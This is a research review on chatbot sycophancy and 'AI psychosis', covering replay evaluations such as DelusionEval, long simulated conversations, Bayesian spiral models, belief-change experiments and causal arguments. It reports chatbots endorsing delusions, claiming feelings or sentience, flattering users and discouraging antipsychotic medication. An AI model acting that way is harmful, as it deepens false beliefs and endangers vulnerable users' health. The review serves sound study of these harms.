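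The logs also contain almost no information about age. Moore and colleagues report that four users gave demographic details (an appendix lists five), and that all were between 30 and 55. The study therefore can't show whether a chatbot replies differently to a 15-year-old, or whether the same replies would affect them differently.

### Replaying real conversations to newer models

Most of the logged messages came from exchanges with GPT-4o, and companies have changed their models a good deal since. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, August 2026) replayed parts of the real conversations to newer models to find out how they would have replied.

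The team cut the logs into passages of up to 20 messages and kept 589 of them, from 18 users. A newer model receives a passage up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scores that reply on 16 codes from the earlier study, and the team then discards the reply. For the user's next message, the newer model receives the original transcript again, with the old chatbot's reply in place of the newer model's. A passage with ten user messages therefore gives ten separate tests.

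The table gives the share of replies that showed each type of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Original transcripts | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional: endorses a delusion, claims sentience or impossible abilities, or talks of awakening | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
| Relational: expresses romance, friendship or a unique bond | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
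| Encourages or assists harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |
| Discourages harm | 25.0% | about 22% | 63.2% |

Comparing GPT-5.4 with the first column would be misleading, because the team picked passages in which the old chatbot had behaved especially badly, and reviewers kept only those that clearly showed the behaviour. A chatbot's replies to the same message vary by chance, so many of the replies in these passages were worse than the old chatbot would usually give. Even an unchanged model would look better if it answered the same messages again.

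This effect can be large. GPT-4o had produced most of the original replies, but when the team ran it again, the share of replies that were delusional fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. Chance may not explain the whole drop, because the ChatGPT app could have added hidden instructions and memories of earlier conversations that the replay leaves out. If these made the original replies worse, the test underestimates how badly models behave in real use.

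The fair comparison is between the two replayed models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Delusional replies were 34.7 percentage points less common with GPT-5.4 (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 41.6), and the drop remained when the team left out any one of the 18 users. Outright endorsement of a delusion fell from 36.7% to 1.2%. Much of what remained was talk of awakening, consciousness and similar themes, which can be harmless in a story. Such talk appeared in 41.1% of GPT-5.4's replies in the passages chosen for it.

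GPT-5.4 could still make serious mistakes. One user had promised to make the chatbot feel things. When the user reminded it of this promise, GPT-5.4 replied that the user had succeeded. GPT-5.4 Mini, a smaller version, responded to the same message by saying that it had no feelings in the human sense.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o, which replaced it as OpenAI's main model. Results also varied widely between companies. In the passages chosen for endorsement of delusions, Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed them in 12.3% of replies, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 32.1% and Grok 4.20 in 62.3%. Models that rarely endorsed delusions were not always safe in other ways. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of replies but discouraged self-harm in just 5.7%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-5.4.

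Letting a model reason before answering made little difference. One possible cause appears in the reasoning text of a larger Qwen model, which often treated the conversation as fiction or role-play and so kept up the persona of a loving, living being. It can be hard to tell from the conversation alone whether the user is also role-playing.

### How the length of a conversation changes the replies

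Because a 20-message passage is only a small part of a conversation with several thousand messages, the team also tested GPT-5.4 with longer excerpts. The model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the standard passages and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added.

One possible explanation is that a long history contains many replies in which the old chatbot went along with the user, and models tend to continue in the same way. Moore and colleagues tried to separate this effect from that of length itself by adjusting for how often the same behaviour had appeared earlier in the conversation. After that adjustment, each extra 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and relational ones by about six, and lowered discouragement of harm by about four. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or encouragement of harm.

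The size of the increase from 30.0% to 41.1% is uncertain. The self-harm passages come from only six users. The test with 350 extra messages left out passages near the start of a conversation, because each passage needed that many messages before it. People may write differently, or be in a worse state, by the time they have sent hundreds of messages. The test also scores every reply in a passage, so some of the failures may be replies to messages about something else. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, especially because several behaviours got worse together.

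Replaying a transcript also makes the newer model continue a conversation in which another chatbot may have spent weeks claiming to be in love. If the newer model had handled the conversation from the start, it might have corrected the user on the first day and never reached that point, or it might have gradually reached it in a different way. The test can't distinguish these outcomes because the user in the transcript can't react to the new reply.

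A more basic limitation is that the test measures what a chatbot writes, not how it affects the reader. A fall in delusional replies from 50.3% to 15.6% does not necessarily mean that two-thirds fewer people become deluded. That depends on how repeated agreement affects a person's beliefs and how many of those people would have become ill anyway.

### Single prompts and long conversations

A simpler test is to send a chatbot one message and grade the answer. Shen and colleagues did this in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (*JAMA Psychiatry*, March 2026). They wrote 79 messages showing signs of psychosis, based on an interview that clinicians use to identify people at risk, and paired them with 79 ordinary messages of similar length and style. In late August 2025 they sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version.

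Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that two clinicians independently gave each reply a blind rating of completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. With the free version of ChatGPT, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for replies to psychotic messages as for replies to ordinary ones, compared with 14 times as high with GPT-4o and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto.

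Odds 43 times as high mean a smaller increase in likelihood. If the clinicians had found fault with 2% of the replies to ordinary messages, for example, they would have found fault with about 47% of the replies to psychotic ones, which is 23 times as many. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 18 to 113 for the free version and 4 to 21 for GPT-5 Auto. JAMA Network points out that the intervals for the three versions overlap, although GPT-5 did better than the free version in a direct comparison.

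This design has two advantages over the studies of chat logs. Clinicians judged the replies, whereas the log studies relied mostly on a language model, and the ordinary messages show how the same chatbot behaves when nothing is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, grandiose or disorganised messages received inappropriate replies more often than messages that stated a delusion. Chatbots may detect a fear of being poisoned more easily than excessive excitement about a great discovery.

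But a test that sends a single message can't show what happens after a hundred. The replayed logs suggest that the model's behaviour changes as the conversation grows. The warning signs may also appear only across several messages. A man might tell a chatbot on Monday that he hardly needs sleep because his project is going so well, on Wednesday that he has resigned from his job to work on it, and on Friday that strangers on the train seem to know about it. A warm reply to the first message would be reasonable, and perhaps to the second too, but anyone who had read all three would be worried. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) argues against single-prompt tests because every reply can look harmless while the whole conversation shows a person becoming ill.

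404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes how Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and his colleagues tested this with one long simulated conversation. They invented a user called Lee, who was depressed and withdrawn and believed that the world was a computer simulation. They drew on published cases and consulted psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They then compared five models' replies at the start, after 50 turns and after all 116.

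At the start, GPT-4o told Lee that it had no emotions or consciousness, but by the end it described itself as a mind that had emerged from their conversations. When Lee suggested stopping his medication, GPT-4o accepted his reasoning and proposed keeping a record of what he noticed while off it. A test that stopped at the first message would have shown none of this behavior. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were also among the riskier models. Gemini warned Lee that his family would see a mental breakdown and might try to medicate him.

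GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became more cautious as the conversation went on. When asked to help with a letter telling Lee's family about the simulation, GPT-5.2 declined to present it as true and offered instead to help him write that he had been frightened and needed support. A single-prompt test could therefore also underrate a model if its first reply is mediocre but it responds to warning signs later.

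This result seems to conflict with the replayed logs, in which GPT-5.4 got worse with more context. The two studies used different models, but the material may matter more. Lee's conversation was written to show a recognisable illness, and each turn added evidence of it. Many of the real users were writing stories, exchanging love letters or discussing physics, and a long history of that kind could make an alarming message look like part of the fiction. Nicholls's result also rests on one invented person, whereas the replayed passages come from 18 real users. More context probably has no single effect, and can either help a model recognise a crisis or draw it further into a shared fiction, depending on the model and the content.

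Most of these tests use an API, a connection meant for software developers, rather than the app the public uses. The app may add its own instructions, memory and safety filters, so a result from one may not hold for the other. The *JAMA Psychiatry* study is an exception, because it used the ChatGPT website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two routes directly in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

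Test results also go out of date quickly. Every model in the DelusionEval study was available by early May 2026, and companies have released newer ones since. Both long-conversation studies found a large improvement in OpenAI's models after GPT-4o, so a user today would probably get fewer of the kind of replies that are common in the 19 logs. The 2026 results can't show how many fewer, or whether the newest models still get worse after several hundred messages.

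## How repeated agreement can strengthen a false belief

A chatbot's agreement can contribute to a delusion only if it changes what the user believes and those changes add up. A mathematical model from February 2026 shows how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly. Experiments on several thousand adults provide mixed evidence about parts of the model.

### A model of one conversation

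Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, imagine a user who is unsure about one yes-or-no question. Their example is whether vaccines are dangerous, and the true answer is that they are safe. The user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning that she changes her confidence by exactly as much as each new fact justifies, given what she assumes about its source. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

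1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current confidence. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts that bear on the question. Some true facts point the wrong way, such as a report of one child's severe allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot tells her one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
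4. The user updates her belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

The sycophancy rate, written π, is the share of replies that are sycophantic, from 0 to 1. Chandra and colleagues define a catastrophic delusional spiral as the user becoming at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds. The chatbot in the model only supports whatever the user said last and has no goal of convincing her of anything.

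In the simulations, a fact that points towards danger turns up with probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Each such fact therefore multiplies the odds of the false belief by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each fact that points towards safety divides them by 1.5. The user starts with a 50% belief that vaccines are dangerous, or odds of 1 to 1.

| Confirming facts minus disconfirming facts | Odds of the false belief | User's confidence in it |
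|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 26 to 1 | 96% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99.2% |

The effect on the user's confidence depends only on how many more confirming than disconfirming facts she receives, so 12 confirming facts in a row have the same effect as 40 confirming and 28 disconfirming ones. When she is 50% confident in the false opinion, she voices it and the true one equally often, and sycophantic replies push her in both directions. Once she is 84% confident, she voices the false opinion in 84% of rounds, and the replies support it each time. A chance run of confirming facts early in the conversation can therefore lead her to become certain of a false opinion.

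### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 sycophancy rates. With an impartial chatbot, spirals into false certainty were very rare because they require a long run of misleading facts. The simulation's settings imply that the chance of a spiral was below 0.8%. When every reply was sycophantic, the user learned nothing about the world and tended to settle on whichever opinion she voiced first. Half of these conversations ended in a spiral. In the other half, the user became just as certain of the truth, but had no better grounds for her belief.

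Even at a rate of 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. Calculating directly from the same settings gives about 31% at a rate of 0.5 and 40% at 0.7. As a rough guide to the rate in real chatbots, Chandra and colleagues cite a test by Fanous and colleagues that found sycophancy in 50% to 70% of replies from leading models. But that test used questions with known answers, mostly in medicine and mathematics, and nobody has measured π in the conversations that led to harm. The 70% figure from the logs of 19 users can't be used as an estimate of π because it includes ordinary encouragement.

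The team also simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said. It caused some spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every rate above zero, so made-up facts alone do not explain the result.

They then tried two remedies. The first was a chatbot that could flatter only by choosing between true facts. By the same direct calculation, this reduces the share of spirals at full sycophancy from 50% to about 15%, because the chatbot has to report a fact in favour of safety whenever both of its facts point that way, which happens 36% of the time. The share stays above the level for an impartial chatbot because a selection of true facts can still mislead.

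The second remedy was making the user aware that the chatbot may flatter her, but not how often. She estimated the sycophancy rate from its replies while also trying to answer the original question. Spirals became much rarer, and a very sycophantic chatbot was no longer the most dangerous kind. At rates of about 0.6 and above, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. At rates between 0.1 and 0.5, the chatbot was still informative enough to be worth believing, and spirals remained significantly more common than with an impartial one.

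The chatbot that told only the truth caused more spirals with a wary user than the one that made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to detect. Combining the two remedies, a truthful chatbot and a wary user, still led to fewer spirals than there were with a trusting user.

### How far the model applies to real users

The model shows that a person can spiral into a false belief without being stupid or ill, but it does not estimate how often this happens. Several of its assumptions also make spirals happen more easily than they would in real life.

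The starting point of 50% matters most. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a user who starts out more confident of the truth is less likely to spiral. Someone who gives an idea a 1% chance would need 23 more confirming than disconfirming facts to reach 99%, and at first she would voice it in only one round out of 100. The Danish patient who came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement presumably did not start out undecided about it. Something else has to make a belief like that seem possible before repeated agreement can strengthen it much.

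Each fact in the model is also new and independent of the others. However, much of what a sycophantic chatbot writes is the same praise in different words, which an ideal reasoner would count only once. People may well count it many times, but the model doesn't include that reasoning error.

The simulated user hears only from one chatbot and has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot to consult. An honest outside source would have much the same effect as a lower sycophancy rate, slowing the spiral and sometimes stopping it. Allan Brooks, for example, gave up his mathematical theory soon after he asked a second chatbot, Gemini, about it.

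A stubborn or inattentive person might resist a false belief better than an ideal reasoner, because they might barely react to replies that a trusting Bayesian would give full weight. This casts doubt on Chandra and colleagues' view that the ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well real people could resist.

Finally, the simulated user is never delusional in the psychiatric sense, because even at 99% confidence she would change her mind if she met enough honest evidence. The model can explain how someone becomes very confident in a false belief, but not why the belief then stops responding to evidence.

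### Experiments on belief and choice

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested the step in which the chatbot chooses the evidence. They asked 557 adults to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but people tend to guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from GPT-5.1.

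When the sequences were random sets of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% found it with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions on choosing sequences. Confidence still rose by 5.4 points in the ordinary chatbot group, while it fell by 56.8 points in the random group as the sequences contradicted people's guesses. A chatbot instructed to pick confirming examples gave similar results, with 8.4% of participants finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

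Flattery seems to have done little harm. In a group whose chatbot praised their thinking but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found the rule, more than in the group with the ordinary chatbot. The harm came from participants never seeing a sequence that contradicted their guess, as the model predicts. Still, this was a five-minute puzzle that participants had no stake in, and the typical wrong answer was only a narrower version of the right one.

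*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments with 3,285 people, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and made them more certain of their views, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, and validation affected how much they enjoyed the conversation. Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, just like the trusting user in the model.

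The strongest evidence against a general spiral comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest or how much money to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot that imitated ordinary consumer products, or talked with a more sycophantic version.

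The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but did not leave people further apart than deciding alone. Of the 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

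Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a certain amount of flattery and correct for it, so only an unusual amount misleads them. In line with this, the choices of people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of less frequent users. Conlon and Schwardmann also point out that in the political experiments, attitudes shifted only with models instructed to agree or disagree, not with standard models.

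The puzzle and the decisions probably gave different results because users received different amounts of unwelcome information. A chatbot that gives 62 arguments for a view and 38 against it is biased, but it still passes on a good deal of unwelcome information. In the number puzzle, the ordinary chatbot passed on almost none. Long delusional exchanges may be closer to the puzzle, but a four-minute conversation about an investment can't show whether they are, because it is too short for an idea to build up and few people are emotionally attached to the answer.

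### Experiments on conflicts and relationships

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

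| Experiment | Rating of being in the right (7-point scale) | Willingness to repair the relationship (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the tone of the reply | 2.07 points higher | 1.34 points lower |
| Imagined dispute, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 1.55 points higher | 1.04 points lower |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 1.03 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

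The figures compare the sycophantic replies with the critical ones. The effect was smallest in the most realistic experiment, but a full point on a seven-point scale is a large change for one conversation. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its influence on their judgement. This suggests that an "AI" label may not protect users, although a warning about flattery might have a different effect.

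Cheng and colleagues accept that the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison is a weakness. Part of the difference they found could come from critical replies making people more willing to apologise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured slightly different things, but criticism may account for a good part of the earlier result.

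In their main work, Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 adults. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Compared with people who used the neutral version, those who used the sycophantic one became more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70).

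Both effects are small, at about 0.2 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group and was no less intellectually humble. It was also no more certain of its own views, and certainty is the outcome closest to a delusional spiral.

This null result is evidence against the idea that three weeks of agreement makes most people generally overconfident. It is weaker evidence about spirals, because the design made it hard for one to develop. Participants picked from a list of 16 topics, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, so a belief from one conversation could not easily grow in the next. Brooks, by contrast, spent 300 hours on a single idea.

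### When the user and the chatbot influence each other

In the vaccine model, the chatbot follows a fixed rule and only the user's beliefs change. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that the user's beliefs and the chatbot's replies both shift. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot's reply supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version. The chatbot then generates its next reply from text that includes this stronger version. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion.

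To illustrate the idea, the team had two copies of GPT-4o-mini hold 300 short conversations. One played a worker with some degree of paranoia whose colleagues had not invited them to lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six styles, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid reply, with coefficients of 0.45 from worker to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to worker.

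Only the first of these numbers is very informative about real conversations, because it measures how a chatbot reacts to paranoid text. The second measures how a language model reacts when imitating a worried worker, and whether a real worried worker would react the same way is disputed.

Augustin and colleagues propose a related "amplification spiral" with three components: sycophancy, copying the user's wording and style, which may build trust, and adding new material based on the user's history and ideas. In one case from the press, a man asked ChatGPT to check a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. ChatGPT reportedly went well beyond agreeing with his suspicion and found references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol.

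Researchers have measured parts of this process separately. For example, in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, the chatbot strongly adapted its language to the user's first message, and users gradually moved towards the chatbot's style. Augustin and colleagues describe the combined spiral as a hypothesis and note that it does not explain why it affects so few users.

### Conditions that may make a spiral more likely

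Researchers have repeatedly proposed four conditions that could explain why most people who receive flattering replies stay well. The evidence is stronger for some than for others.

For ordinary judgements, trust in a chatbot's competence seems to matter more than belief that it has feelings. In a general-knowledge task, seeing the chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious. In experiments on conflicts, sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser objective, but a warm, human-like tone did not increase the effect. Nobody knows whether the same holds for people who have fallen in love with a chatbot. Believing that a chatbot has a mind may contribute to delusions, since many reported ones involve a sentient or loving AI. People who use companion chatbots more also attribute more consciousness to ChatGPT, according to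 research that Dohnány and colleagues review, but this is a correlation.

Several clinical reports, including that of Ms. A, describe sleep loss. Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that tiredness and long solitary sessions make it easier to lose touch with shared reality. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that a chatbot's constant availability may itself disturb sleep. Both ideas are plausible, but for chatbots they are still only proposals. None of the experiments on sycophancy varied how much people slept, and sleeplessness can also be an early symptom of mania.

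The evidence on isolation is better, though it doesn't cover delusions. Two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, linked heavy chatbot use to loneliness and emotional dependence, especially among the most isolated participants. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The three-week trial avoids that problem by assigning chatbots at random, and it found lower satisfaction with other people but no withdrawal from them. The claim that isolated users spiral because nobody contradicts them fits the mathematical model but has not been tested.

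The fourth condition is a change in how a person weighs evidence as psychosis emerges. Psychiatrists use the term "aberrant salience" for experiencing neutral events, such as a car alarm or a number plate, as deeply meaningful. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* applies this idea to a man who used a chatbot to make sense of his psychedelic experiences. The chatbot recast his symptoms as a spiritual awakening. The report suggests that such replies made his unusual thoughts feel even more important, and that he formed delusions to explain the feeling. This is an interpretation of one case, in which drugs also played a part.

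On reasoning tasks that don't involve a chatbot, people with psychosis often reach firm conclusions from very little evidence. If a user with this tendency tripled the odds in the model after each confirming fact, instead of multiplying them by 1.5, she would go from 50% to above 99% after five facts instead of 12. If she also counted neutral events as evidence, she could reach that level with little help from the chatbot. No experiment has yet measured how much weight people with emerging psychosis give to a chatbot's replies.

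## Whether chatbots trigger, worsen or only accompany illness

Experiments show that a chatbot's replies can shift what people believe. It is harder to tell whether such replies have made anyone ill, because people become psychotic for many other reasons, and many of them now use a chatbot.

### Four roles a chatbot can play

In a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, the computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and the psychiatrist John Torous argued that the label "AI psychosis" lumps together several different situations. They distinguished four roles, which Torous explained in an interview, Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*

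| Role | What the chatbot does | Torous's example |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off psychotic symptoms in someone who has never had them | A person who was unlikely to fall ill starts using a chatbot and then shows signs of psychosis |
| Amplifier | Worsens an existing illness | A patient who was managing well stays up all night in a make-believe romance with a chatbot, sleeps less and sees fewer people |
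| Co-author | Helps to develop a harmful story over many exchanges and encourages the user to act on it | A British teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had supported his claim to be an assassin |
| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | A person who is developing schizophrenia decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers |

"Catalyst" and "amplifier" are claims about cause. "Co-author" describes how the delusion took shape, and "object" describes only what the delusion is about. A chatbot can therefore play several roles at once, or be the object of a delusion without affecting the illness. Torous thinks the person in the last example would probably develop schizophrenia even if someone took the chatbot away.

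Researchers draw the line between catalyst and amplifier differently. Torous reserves "amplifier" for patients with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) classifies most of its patients as amplifier cases, but requires only that their symptoms began before the chatbot made them worse. A woman whose first strange ideas appeared two weeks before she began using a chatbot heavily would count as an amplifier case under this definition but not under Torous's.

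The distinction still matters because the two roles may involve different psychology. Augustin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot acts as an amplifier when someone already finds too much meaning in neutral events. They think catalyst cases are more like those of people who come to believe a conspiracy theory or join a cult, mainly through social influence and the absence of dissenting voices. If they are right, a history of psychosis would be a poor guide to who is at risk of a catalyst case.

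### A case that fits every role

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms), ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over six nights. He was euphoric, talked fast, approached strangers and had long, intense conversations with GPT-4o. He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because of its link with AI.

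He later gave his doctors the transcript. ChatGPT had given some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan, but it mostly praised him. When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually don't realise they are off balance, whereas he was checking in and wanted care. It suggested ways to publicise his revelations and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency department doctors had prescribed. He declined the drug, saying that a chatbot's advice had influenced him, and doctors detained him for assessment because they feared he would come to harm.

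All four roles fit to some extent. The man had never had psychosis before, as a catalyst case requires, but the drugs came first, and Shah and Morrin consider them the more likely cause. The replies may have amplified a mania that had already begun. ChatGPT helped write the story of his awakening, and his delusions were partly about AI.

The man's mania and his chatbot use may also have made each other worse. Mania keeps people awake and full of ideas at hours when their friends are asleep but a chatbot still replies. The chatbot's answers encouraged the man's ideas and gave him more to talk about. The conversation also took up time when he might have slept, and lack of sleep makes mania worse.

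The patient might have refused olanzapine without the chatbot's encouragement, although the refusal looks like its clearest effect because he gave its advice as a reason. People with mania often refuse medication because they feel well. Some weeks later, in a private hospital, he stopped taking olanzapine against medical advice, even though his care plan by then restricted chatbot use. He recovered anyway, and called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

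Torous would like clinicians to ask whether AI was the catalyst in a case instead of whether the case is "AI psychosis". For this man, AI probably wasn't the catalyst. It is harder to determine how much the chatbot worsened an episode that drugs had started, and deciding whether to call it "AI psychosis" can't settle that.

### The causal argument

Anyone who claims that chatbots make people psychotic has to establish four premises:

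1. The delusions followed heavy use.
2. This happens more often than chance would produce.
3. The chatbot's replies contributed, beyond the effects of lost sleep or drugs.
4. With less use, there would have been less harm.

A chatbot is the catalyst of an illness only if all four premises are true. It can be an amplifier even if the illness began before the person used it, but the worsening must come after the use. It can be the object of a delusion even if all four premises are false.

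### Which came first

Chat logs are dated, so they can show that heavy use began before the crisis. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to hospital because she had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. They had found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that a peer she liked felt the same way. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

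The chatbot may have supplied material for the girl's delusions, since the content matches, but neither that match nor the sequence of events establishes what started them. She also had a cold, a mild fever and fluctuating confusion, and she had not slept at all for a week. Fever with confusion can be a sign of a physical illness that affects the brain, and her doctors carried out extensive tests.

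Even when heavy chatbot use seems to come before psychosis, the order can mislead, because psychosis usually starts before the family notices it. Schizophrenia and related illnesses usually follow a period, called the prodrome, in which a person has milder symptoms and begins to function less well. Someone in that state may withdraw from friends, sleep badly and start asking odd questions, which are easy to put to a chatbot. Heavy use would then be an early sign of illness, like the showers that Sarma's patient took when manic. Researchers call this reverse causation. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, a case paper from 2026, notes that loneliness may draw people to chatbots in the same way.

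The best data on this question come from *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026). In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed young Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed answers from 952 people aged 18 to 25. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux classed the 28% who scored 20 or more as being at elevated risk of psychosis.

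| | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever used generative AI | 90% | 88% |
| *Among those who had used it:* | | |
| Used chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Started six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% |
| Usually spent more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Saw AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Agreed that AI had shown them how others try to control their actions | 25.3% | 6.1% |

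People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI, but were about twice as likely to use it intensively. They used it more often, but session length did not differ significantly, contrary to what the paper's abstract implies. The survey therefore provides little evidence about the very long conversations in the reported cases.

These figures fit reverse causation well. If ordinary chatbot use raised the risk much, users should have scored clearly higher than people who had never used a chatbot, but the average scores were close (13.9 and 13.1). However, only 106 people had never used one, so the margin of error allows for a difference of about four points. Heavy use could still have worsened symptoms in some participants, or loneliness or poor sleep could have led to both the symptoms and the use. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that a survey taken at a single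 moment can't separate these explanations.

The link in the last row of the table is partly automatic because the two measures overlap. A person who already believes that others control their actions will score highly on the risk questionnaire and will probably also agree with a statement that AI has revealed this control. A high score is only a reason for a proper assessment, and most of the 28% would not meet the clinical criteria for a psychotic illness.

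At least one study of milder problems has followed people over time. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes research on Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict a later decline in mental health. This is some evidence of reverse causation, in which poor mental health leads to AI dependence, though psychosis may work differently.

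### How many cases chance would produce

Many people would have a first episode of psychosis soon after using a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of people aged 18 to 64 and arrived at an incidence of 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 22.0 to 31.7. Among a billion chatbot users, that rate gives

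1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 first episodes a year,

or about 730 a day. The confidence interval runs from 220,000 to 317,000. If each of these people had taken up chatbots at some random point in the year before falling ill, about 22,000 would have done so within a month of the first episode. Many would have talked to the chatbot about their delusions, because people talk about what preoccupies them.

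The estimate is rough because rates varied greatly between studies, nearly four-fifths of the studies came from Europe, and chatbot users are not a random sample of adults. It also leaves out relapses. Even if the true figure were a fifth as large, it would far exceed the few hundred cases that journalists and support groups have collected, so those cases can't show whether psychosis has become more common.

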